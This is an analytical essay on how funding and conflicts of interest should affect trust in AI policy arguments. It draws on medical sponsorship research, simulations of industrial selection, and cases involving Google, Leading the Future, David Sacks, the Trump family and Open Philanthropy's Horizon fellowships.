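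In this example, a condemnation from the disinterested expert is stronger evidence than one from the paid expert, even though the paid expert would be speaking against her interest and people sometimes treat such statements as the most credible kind. The disinterested expert's condemnation raises belief that the policy is bad to 87.5 per cent. The paid expert's would raise it further only if she almost never condemned a good policy. If she condemned 2 of the good ones instead of 5, her condemnation would raise belief to 91 per cent.

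People rarely make statements against their own financial interest, partly because they can lose their funding for it. The cardiologist Roger Winkle had contracts with drug companies to study drugs for irregular heartbeat. Holman and Bruner report that the companies cancelled the contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. In AI policy, PICO California has supported stricter oversight of the OpenAI Foundation, one of its funders. That support deserves more weight than praise from another of the foundation's grantees would.

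People can easily misjudge someone's interest. An AI developer that asks for regulation may be arguing against its own profits, or it may expect the rules to help it, as critics say of Anthropic's warnings. If it expects to gain, its request is an ordinary paid endorsement, and the right figure is closer to 54 per cent than to 80.

### The evidence from medicine and tobacco

The best evidence that funding matters comes from a review for Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. For Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and four colleagues collected 75 papers, each of which had compared studies of drugs or medical devices sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical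 Science*. The main results were:

| What the reviewers compared | Papers pooled | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
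| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. The interval for harms is too wide to support a conclusion. The last row shows that sponsored studies were more likely to draw conclusions that their own data didn't support.

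Sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups or followed them up, and they did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). A reader checking each study this way would therefore have missed the difference. This limits the principle that funding matters little when evidence can be checked, because checking studies one at a time can miss a bias in the whole collection.

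The Cochrane figures don't prove that sponsorship caused the favourable results, because companies might sponsor trials of better drugs. To address this, Oostrom compared trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's manufacturer, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across her whole sample, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its manufacturer was involved. Companies did tend to test better drugs and choose weaker competitors, but the effect remained when the drugs were the same.

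She attributes most of the effect to selective publication. Trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published, and the effect shrank when she added unpublished trials. This also helps explain why the Cochrane reviewers' checks found so little, since examining published trials cannot reveal unpublished ones. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register in advance, and the effect has been smaller since then. Other practices changed in the same period, so registration may not account for the whole decline.

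A high rate of favourable results isn't enough to show bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. The 92 per cent rate is close to the paid expert's, but to apply Bayes' rule a reader would also have to know how many of the products were good. Many may have been, since companies have little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug that has already done badly in small ones.

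Industry-funded studies can also report smaller benefits than other studies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found this pattern in animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. A possible explanation is that companies want accurate results at that stage because they lose a lot of money if they move a useless drug into human trials. But 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies drew conclusions in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 studies without industry money.

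Critics of industry funding most often have tobacco in mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that scientists with tobacco money were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, and that reviews of sugar and obesity by researchers with soda industry money showed a similar pattern. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) point out in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* that the tobacco companies also paid for research on the genetic causes of cancer. Cancer does have genetic causes, and a scientist could study them honestly, but the companies still gained because findings about genes gave people something other than cigarettes to talk about.

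### How a funder can shift a field without corrupting anyone

Suppose 100 disinterested experts consider a policy, with the same rates as before. If the policy is good, about 90 endorse it. If it is bad, about 30 do. A company that wants ten experts to endorse the policy publicly can find them in either case and pay them to write and travel, without asking anyone to change a word. An audience that hears only from those ten learns almost nothing about the policy. Each of the ten can truthfully say that the money didn't affect her opinion, but the audience hears that opinion because of the money. To learn something about the policy, the audience would have to ask how many of the 100 agree with her, or hear from experts chosen without knowledge of their views.

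Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection and illustrate it with the drugs that Winkle studied. Irregular heartbeats come before most heart attacks, so many cardiologists in the 1970s and 1980s expected drugs that suppressed them to save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and his group counted deaths. Winkle and Joel Morganroth measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks instead of years and costs far less. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick method. Those researchers published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became standard even among people without industry money. Then a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

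Morganroth had recommended the quick method before he worked with the companies, and many industry-funded researchers helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner accept that conflicts of interest were present, but they don't think those were the main cause. To show that selection could be enough without them, they built a computer simulation in which funding cannot influence anyone's judgement:

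1. Twenty researchers choose between giving a drug and giving nothing. Patients really recover 45 per cent of the time with the drug and 50 per cent without it, but the researchers don't know this.
2. In each round, every researcher runs trials of whichever option she thinks is better. The most productive researchers run 100 trials and the least productive run 50. All of them then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
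3. Researchers use different methods, so the drug looks better in some people's trials than in others'. The simulation draws each researcher's apparent recovery rates at random from a bell curve around the true ones. A wider curve means more diverse methods.
4. In each round there is a 2 per cent chance that one researcher retires. The newcomer copies the methods of someone already in the field, and is more likely to copy a more productive colleague. Someone who runs twice as many trials is twice as likely to be copied.
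5. A company funds every researcher whose method makes the drug's recovery rate look more than three percentage points better than it is, which means above 48 per cent. The money pays for 20 extra trials per round, or 100 in a more generous version.

The extra trials the company funded gave colleagues more favourable data and made newcomers more likely to learn the favourable method. Even modest funding made the researchers significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced that likelihood further. Diverse methods sometimes led the field to the wrong answer even without a company involved, but the company could do harm only if methods varied, because otherwise it had no favourable method to select.

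Independent funding can worsen the bias that company money introduces. Holman and Bruner modeled a public agency that funded the most productive researchers, and it tended to reward those whom company funding had already made productive. The modeled field did much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real agency could do this, because researchers' disclosures of industry money are so unreliable.

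They also criticise the simulation because the company in it knows in advance which methods favour the drug, which no real company could know. In their own version, with 100 scientists and 400 rounds, the company has to use the results it gets to learn whom to fund. The company could still stop the field from agreeing on the truth, and when methods were very diverse, it could lead the field to agree on the wrong answer. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random offset much of the damage.

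Simulations like these show that selection could bias a field without any dishonesty, but they don't show how often it does. In both, scientists never change their methods, which probably makes the problem look more lasting than it is. The cardiologists, for example, eventually ran a trial that counted deaths. A funder may not even need to pay for research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes selective sharing, in which a company publicises the favourable results that independent scientists produce anyway. It also notes that selection makes selective sharing more effective, because it gives the company more favourable results to share.

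### From drug trials to policy forecasts

Industrial selection can easily occur in AI policy, because it requires only experts with different methods, a funder who can choose among them, and a field in which people who produce more have more influence. A forecaster who extrapolates from recent progress in AI may expect severe risks soon, while one who looks at how slowly earlier technologies spread may not. A company worried about regulation could fund the more sceptical forecaster. A philanthropist who funded the other out of worry about catastrophe would affect the field in the same way, even with nothing to gain financially. Because of this selection, agreement among one funder's grantees is weaker evidence than it looks. Selection alone doesn't show that the grantees are wrong, though, and it moves the field closer to the truth if the funder happens to favour the more accurate method.

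Selective publication is also a problem in policy research, and may be worse there than in medicine. A think tank that commissions a study of a bill and dislikes the result can usually choose not to publish it, because policy research has no general equivalent of the medical journals' registration rule. The tendency of sponsored studies to claim more than their data support is also a greater concern in policy reports, which devote more of their text to conclusions and less to data.

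The Cochrane risk ratios do not apply to AI policy research. They come from thousands of studies of products with an obvious owner, which measured similar outcomes and often had independent studies to compare them with. AI policy has far fewer studies, and they address different questions. Taking 27 per cent off the credibility of every company-funded report on AI would mean applying a number from a different subject. Research on the studies that technology companies fund is closer, though most of those studies aren't about policy either.

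The biggest difference between medicine and AI policy is that medical claims can often be tested in trials. Doctors stopped believing that suppressing irregular heartbeats saves lives after researchers counted deaths in a trial. Nobody can run a trial of a law against a catastrophe that has never happened, and a forecast that a law will drive AI companies abroad is hard to test unless the law passes. An error that funding helped spread could therefore last much longer in AI policy than in cardiology, whether it exaggerates the danger of AI or the cost of regulating it. Until there are results, readers mostly have to trust the forecaster, so the forecaster's funding matters more than it would for a trial with public data. Forecasters can reduce the need for trust by publishing their assumptions and making shorter-term predictions that others can score.

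Policy recommendations also depend on value judgements, such as how much economic growth to give up for a small reduction in the risk of disaster. If a drug company's money distorts an estimate of how many patients recover, a later trial can correct it, but no trial can show that a think tank has put the wrong value on growth. Readers who know what a donor wants can at least look for that value judgement in the report and decide whether they share it.

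## Arguments from funding against industry-backed voices

Critics of the AI industry cite financial ties to question the views of academics who take company grants, politicians who benefit from industry advertising, and officials who own AI shares. The evidence is often enough to establish a conflict of interest, but more is needed to show that money changed what someone wrote or decided. Many of the published figures show only a correlation between company money and certain topics or opinions.

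### Company money in academic research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a covert effort by the cigarette maker Philip Morris to find European scientists who would testify against rules on second-hand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla went through the websites and CVs of tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They recorded who had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

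| Professors | Company money | None | Unknown | Share, where funding is known | Lowest and highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| Those who work on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| Those who have published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |

The last column gives the range of possible shares, depending on whether none or all of the professors with unknown funding had company money. The range is wide because so many professors published nothing about their funding. Professors who wrote about AI ethics were no more likely to have company money than AI researchers in general, so the figures give no sign that companies were singling out ethicists.

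*The Grey Hoodie Project* also reports that 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with a known history, or 97 per cent, had some financial tie to these companies. This counts doctoral fellowships and internships at any point in a career. By the same measure, one of the paper's two authors has a tie, since Mohamed Abdalla discloses that he once interned at Google. An old internship is a weak reason to doubt anyone's paper, including his.

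The comparison with tobacco is weakest on intent. The tobacco industry's research council usually let lawyers choose the projects, and they refused any that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The industry paid for research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Outsiders know this because lawsuits made the companies' internal documents public. Nobody has comparable documents about technology companies' grants, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that the companies mean to influence academics. They also concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that a death from smoking is easier to trace than harm from an algorithm. They acknowledge, too, that four elite universities don't represent other universities.

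*The Grey Hoodie Project* acknowledges that it chose to compare technology companies to tobacco companies partly because a "negative gut reaction" would make readers take the problem more seriously. But people react that way because cigarette makers hid evidence that their product was killing people, and the paper presents no evidence of anything similar in technology companies' grants.

The argument's best evidence of influence concerns a company's own staff. Reuters reported in 2020 that Google had told its scientists, in internal documents, to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations teams before publishing on certain topics. These instructions influenced the scientists' conduct, though readers of their papers could see that they worked for Google. Google has denied that a wish to influence policy drives its work with universities. A former employee of its policy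 department disputed this and described using a professor to influence policy. Google has also made an argument from funding itself. When the watchdog Campaign for Accountability attacked its academic funding in 2017, Google pointed out that its rival Oracle was paying the watchdog.

### More recent measurements

Company ties have since become more common in AI research. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, studied natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. About 28 per cent of papers from 2000 to 2024 had at least one author from industry, and more than a third did in 2024. Bosten and Kleinberg count every such paper as a conflict of interest, which is too broad. For example, a Google engineer who publishes a faster way to train a model has disclosed her employer, and readers can test the method. *Big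 Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies attract more citations and draw more heavily on recent work.

Research on how a company's products affect people raises a more serious concern, because an unwelcome result could cost the company money or lead to regulation. The most careful recent study of this problem, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. It checked whether each of the 1,210 authors had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or collaborated with their employees. It counted only ties within each journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

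Forty-nine per cent of the articles had at least one author with such a tie, but only 20 per cent mentioned any link to industry. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared that they had no competing interests, 42 per cent had such a tie.

Some of these ties are slight. A joint paper with a Microsoft researcher counts as a tie even if the article is about Twitter. But the search probably missed a lot of funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

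The money goes to a small group. Only 21 per cent of authors had a tie, and a tenth of them accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company support. Almost everyone who had published six or more of the articles had a tie. Journals tend to choose such prominent people as editors, and 34 per cent of the 80 academic editors had ties. Editors with ties sometimes handled papers by their recent co-authors, which independent editors never did.

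The study also estimates that only one article in five was free of ties among authors, editors and reviewers. This estimate is less certain because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to let the journals name them.

Articles on why people share misinformation had industry ties more often than average, and articles on how platforms work had them less often. A company would probably prefer people to discuss its users' choices rather than its platform's design. But articles on mental health, an awkward subject for these companies, had ties about as often as the rest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether companies changed what researchers wanted to study or funded people whose interests already suited them, as in industrial selection. They also didn't test whether articles with ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies than independent articles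 on the same question. The Cochrane reviewers made that comparison for drugs, so the evidence of a funding effect is much stronger in medicine than in social media research.

Academics who work with companies have two common replies. One is that peer review catches bias. Abdalla and Abdalla often heard this when they presented their work, and they answer that medicine also has peer review and still treats industry funding as a problem. The other, stronger reply is that only the companies can supply the data or run experiments across a whole platform, so researchers who refused all contact would have to leave some questions unstudied. That is a good reason to accept a tie, but the article should still disclose it. Bak-Coleman's co-authors list their own ties, including conference accommodation paid for by Google and Meta and Microsoft's funding of a centre where two of them work.

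These studies show that conflicts of interest are common and that authors often fail to disclose them. They show only an association between ties and topics.

### New America and Google

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Barry Lynn, who ran a programme on monopolies at the Washington think tank New America, published a statement praising the fine. In August the New York Times reported that New America had received more than $21 million since 1999 from Google, from Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, and from his family's foundation. According to the Times, Schmidt, a former chair of New America's board, told its president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was unhappy with the statement. Within days she told Lynn that his team would have to leave.

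Lynn blamed the decision on Google's funding. Google denied any part in it. Slaughter also denied that the funding was the reason, and said Lynn had repeatedly failed to meet New America's standards of openness and collegiality. In an email that the Times quoted, she told him that the decision had nothing to do with the content of his work, but she also accused him of endangering the whole institution.

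New America had a conflict of interest. Readers relied on it for independent research, and its president, Slaughter, had to decide whether to keep Lynn while he was criticising one of its largest donors. The complaint, the timing and the email are also much better evidence of influence than any count of grants. They don't prove it, because the same statement could have escalated a real dispute over Lynn's conduct. Even if money did decide the matter, Google may not have asked for anything, since Slaughter could have acted out of her own worry about losing a donor.

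### Leading the Future's election spending

Leading the Future has been fairly open about wanting a single set of national rules. The group promises "a positive, forward-looking agenda for AI innovation" on its website, as quoted in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Critics accuse it of buying a Congress that will leave the industry alone.

Besides Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans, the network's named donors include the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, according to HR NEWS. The network said it raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's filing for the period showed $50.3 million raised directly. Its largest donors also gave heavily elsewhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million and the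 Brockmans' at $50 million, mostly to help Republicans. Not all of this money was related to AI.

Before the election, Scripps News reviewed FEC records showing spending in 36 House and Senate races. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries, where it thought it could do the most to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI. It spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, citing TechCrunch.

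Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still undecided. Many of the 48 were running in safe seats and would have won anyway, so the count is weak evidence of the group's influence. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing WIRED. The most expensive loser was Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Published figures for the support she received range from over $2 million to $4.8 million, partly because some include spending by Building the Future, a newer super PAC closely linked to the network. Even the defeat of Alex Bores is hard to attribute to the group's money, since Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him.

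A member of Congress can have a conflict of interest because voters rely on her judgement about AI and she also wants to keep her seat. Most politicians who depend on expensive campaigns are in this position, whoever funds them. The donors, as advocates, don't have a conflict of interest.

Money could affect Congress by changing who gets elected, even if no member changes their mind. Leading the Future supported Representative Jay Obernolte in his June primary as one of its "proven legislative champions", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Obernolte co-authored the draft bill that would cancel many state AI laws. The group was probably rewarding a view he already held.

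Sacha Haworth, who runs the watchdog Tech Oversight Project, makes a different accusation, that the group set out to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. An attack on one candidate might frighten many others. That would influence how legislators act, but proving it would require finding one who dropped or weakened a bill because of the threat, and the post-election reports name none. Such evidence is hard to find because a politician who has kept quiet out of fear is unlikely to say so. Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist and one of the group's two leaders, says that it supports "responsible policies that protect workers, families, and communities" and wants the United States to keep its lead in AI.

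The general election probably set back any plan to frighten Congress. After it became clear how unpopular data centres and AI were, the two largest AI networks put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept relayed by HR NEWS. Miller and colleagues report that several Democrats won by campaigning against data centres. Saurav Ghosh of Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News before the election that the spending would "pay off once the new Congress takes office". The new Congress takes office in January 2027, so nobody can check his prediction yet.

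### David Sacks's investments

In December 2024 Donald Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks was a special government employee, a status meant for people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. It allowed him to remain a paid general partner at his firm, Craft Ventures. US criminal law bars officials from taking part in government decisions that affect their own investments, unless they get a waiver.

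David Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. In June 2025, Axios (2025) reported on a White House memo indicating that he was also selling his stakes in Meta, xAI and similar companies. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report that followed a New York Times investigation.

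The White House gave Sacks waivers for the investments he kept. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes one from March 2025 as covering "any conflict of interest" in matters affecting the digital asset industry as a whole. Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked serious analysis and were meant to let Sacks profit from his position. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), eight Democratic and independent members of Congress calculated that the administration was on its 167th business day and asked Sacks how many of those days he had worked. Craft said that Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit on days worked.

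Sacks replied on his podcast that he had given up "hundreds of millions of dollars" of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. According to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks* (2025), his lawyers accused the Times of ignoring ethics guidance and relying on debunked allegations.

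The sales made Sacks's conflict less severe, since AI developers and the companies that run large data centres have the most at stake in AI policy. But he kept other investments, and a waiver gives an official legal permission to act despite an interest without removing it. Trump and the public were relying on Sacks to judge which AI rules would serve the country, and he stood to gain if AI companies did well, so he had a conflict of interest under the Institute of Medicine's definition. Its severity is harder to judge, because the figure of 400 is the number of investments, not their value, and many may be small stakes in companies that use AI without depending on it. Others are more directly tied to AI, such as Craft's investment in Replit, an AI coding start-up listed in Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

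None of this reporting shows that Sacks's investments changed his advice. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that Sacks had sought for months, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it, and companies like those in Craft's portfolio could benefit. But Sacks argued for the policy in public, and many people without AI shares also prefer one set of national rules to fifty. Stephen Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a fierce opponent of the policy, told NPR that his bigger problem with Sacks was "his judgment", not the conflicts. That objection is more useful because Sacks can answer it by defending the policy.

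Sacks stepped down in May 2026 but still co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. In September he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that development should continue, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. His views had not changed with his job. They might be sincere, or they might suit an investor, and an investor can easily hold them for both reasons. (Sacks has made similar accusations about the motives of AI safety advocates.)

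### The Trump family and the interior secretary

The Washington Post reported on 20 September 2026 that Trump's family businesses had become "increasingly intertwined" with the AI boom while he resisted calls to slow AI down (quoted in Goddard 2026, *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts*). His accounts have made almost 30,000 disclosed trades since he returned to office, including trades in Micron, Dell and GE Vernova, which supply chips, servers and power equipment. Shares in all three fell that week after Dario Amodei's warning about advanced AI, according to NDTV's *Trump's Family Invests Heavily In AI As He Resists Slowdown Calls*. A slowdown could therefore cost the president money.

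Donald Trump's sons are also invested in AI. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital, which has stakes in xAI, Perplexity and the chip maker Cerebras, and Eric Trump invests through another firm, according to Reporter.gr's *Η οικογένεια Τραμπ έχει κάνει... all in στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*. 1789 Capital responds that Donald Trump Jr. raises money, does marketing and shares in the profits, but has no seat on the committee that picks investments.

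The White House says there are no conflicts of interest, but Trump's defenders describe the arrangements in different ways. According to Fortune (2026), Eric Trump said the family's assets were in a "blind trust" invested in broad market indexes, while a White House spokesman told the magazine the president's assets were in a trust managed by his children. A blind trust normally has an independent trustee, as Good Morning America noted, and its owner isn't supposed to know what it holds. The Trump Organization says outside institutions make every investment decision and many trades are automated. This is plausible, since an automated account that copies an index by buying each share separately would make thousands of trades.

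Outside managers are a good answer to the charge that Trump chooses shares because of what he knows as president. They don't remove the conflict of interest, because he can learn from his own disclosures what he owns and then make policy that affects it. A holding in a broad index would be a minor concern, as it is for millions of Americans. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين تتقاطع السياسة مع الذكاء الاصطناعي... استثمارات ترمب تثير الجدل*, citing a New York Times review, reports that Trump's disclosures since January 2025 show at least 80 purchases of Nvidia shares and bonds, worth $80.5 million. In November 2026 Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive after Trump assured its board that Huang was no threat to national security. The shares rose by more than 30 per cent. The criminal law that Sacks needed a waiver from doesn't apply to the president.

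Olalde (2026) reports in *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands* that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has tens of millions of dollars invested in the AI industry and is leading the effort to let technology companies build data centres on the public land he oversees. A federal report found that 91.3 million acres of public land could be used for data centres. Burgum's investments create a conflict of interest, but they don't show why he favours the plan, which is also the policy of the president he works for.

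The critics' allegation that comes closest to bribery involves the United Arab Emirates. *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that investors tied to the UAE government bought a large stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company a few months before the country gained access to advanced American AI chips. Some congressional Democrats called this corruption, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish that the purchase was connected to the chip access, and an administration that wanted to sell American technology abroad might have approved the chips anyway.

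Trump's opposition to a slowdown has other possible explanations. He worries about losing to China, he is close to technology executives, and he treats the stock market as a measure of his success. Representative Jamie Raskin has opened an inquiry into decisions that benefited companies backed by 1789 Capital. Democrats will control the House from January 2027 and can then subpoena records. Unlike lists of investments, emails about why officials made those decisions could show whether money influenced them.

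## Arguments from funding against AI safety advocates

Critics accuse AI safety advocates of using philanthropists' money to push present harms off the political agenda, of frightening the public so that AI companies get the rules they want, and of working as a coordinated network that looks like many independent groups. Critics often make these accusations together, but each needs different evidence, and some are hard to reconcile. For example, Anthropic's executives could warn about AI to hurt their competitors without believing the warnings, but if they warn because they belong to a movement that fears AI, they do believe them.

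### Open Philanthropy's money in Washington

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In 2022, Open Philanthropy effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology policy fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay these salaries.

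Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's top lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for two congressional committees with major influence over AI rules.

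Open Philanthropy also gave money directly to think tanks that advise US policymakers on AI, especially the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Recipient | When | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | AI safety work, according to Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million | Starting the centre |
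| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Further funding |
| Horizon | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | The first group of fellows |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Research on biosecurity |

RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both of its grants at his discretion. He had been CSET's founding director, and in September 2023 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board.

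Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the network's concern with speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that legislators would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried that Congress would adopt the funder's priorities without knowing about the conflicts of interest behind them. Tim Stretton of the watchdog POGO said that, regardless of their beliefs, congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws from which it could gain.

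Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the organisation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. RAND said strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing its findings, and that Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic. CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

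Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, a Horizon fellow who advised a senator on AI rules had a conflict of interest. The senator relied on the fellow's judgement, and the fellow's salary came from a funder with strong views on those rules. The conflict is less severe if permanent staff supervise the fellow, as Heinrich's office described.

Stretton was less accurate when he said that the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker, and the money it gave OpenAI was not an investment. But it had close ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz had taken part in a $124 million investment in the company, and Luke Muehlhauser, a senior officer at Open Philanthropy, sat on its board, though Levine said he had no financial interest. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropy, which stops him from getting richer, but the philanthropy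 still has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

There is some evidence that Open Philanthropy preferred fellows who shared its concerns. A document it last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but that candidates did not have to share any particular worldview. People interested in catastrophic risk can disagree about how likely it is, so this criterion is weaker than an ideological test. It would still be enough to produce the kind of selection Holman and Bruner describe, in which a funder shifts a field without changing anyone's mind.

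Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was wielding its influence "covertly". That word is too strong for the Horizon fellowships, since Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. It better describes an April 2023 email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher. He attached a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep the document and its attribution off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was not yet final.

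Horizon has grown since then. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, and that Horizon has placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. One of the hosts, Senator Jim Banks, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether his fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon says the host organisation decides what a fellow works on. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation.

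### Whether present harms lost out

A critic who argues that this money crowded out attention to present harms has to show that the funded experts drew attention to catastrophic risk, that Congress had little attention to spare, and that some measure on bias, privacy or jobs suffered as a result.

Alstott, one of the funded experts, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

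Venkatasubramanian expected Congress to take up AI once and then lose interest. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but it was wrong. Senators were still holding hearings on AI in the autumn of 2026, including one on rogue AI agents that the newsletter writer thezvi describes at length in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Venkatasubramanian could fairly point out that this hearing was about loss of control rather than discrimination.

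The weakest part of the accusation is the claim that catastrophic risks displaced present harms on the policy agenda. Politico did not name any bill or hearing on present harms that was dropped in favour of one on catastrophic risks. RAND's spokesman said that analysts can discuss both kinds of risk at the same time, and CSET said that some of its researchers emphasised current harms. In the month before Politico's investigation was published, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended.

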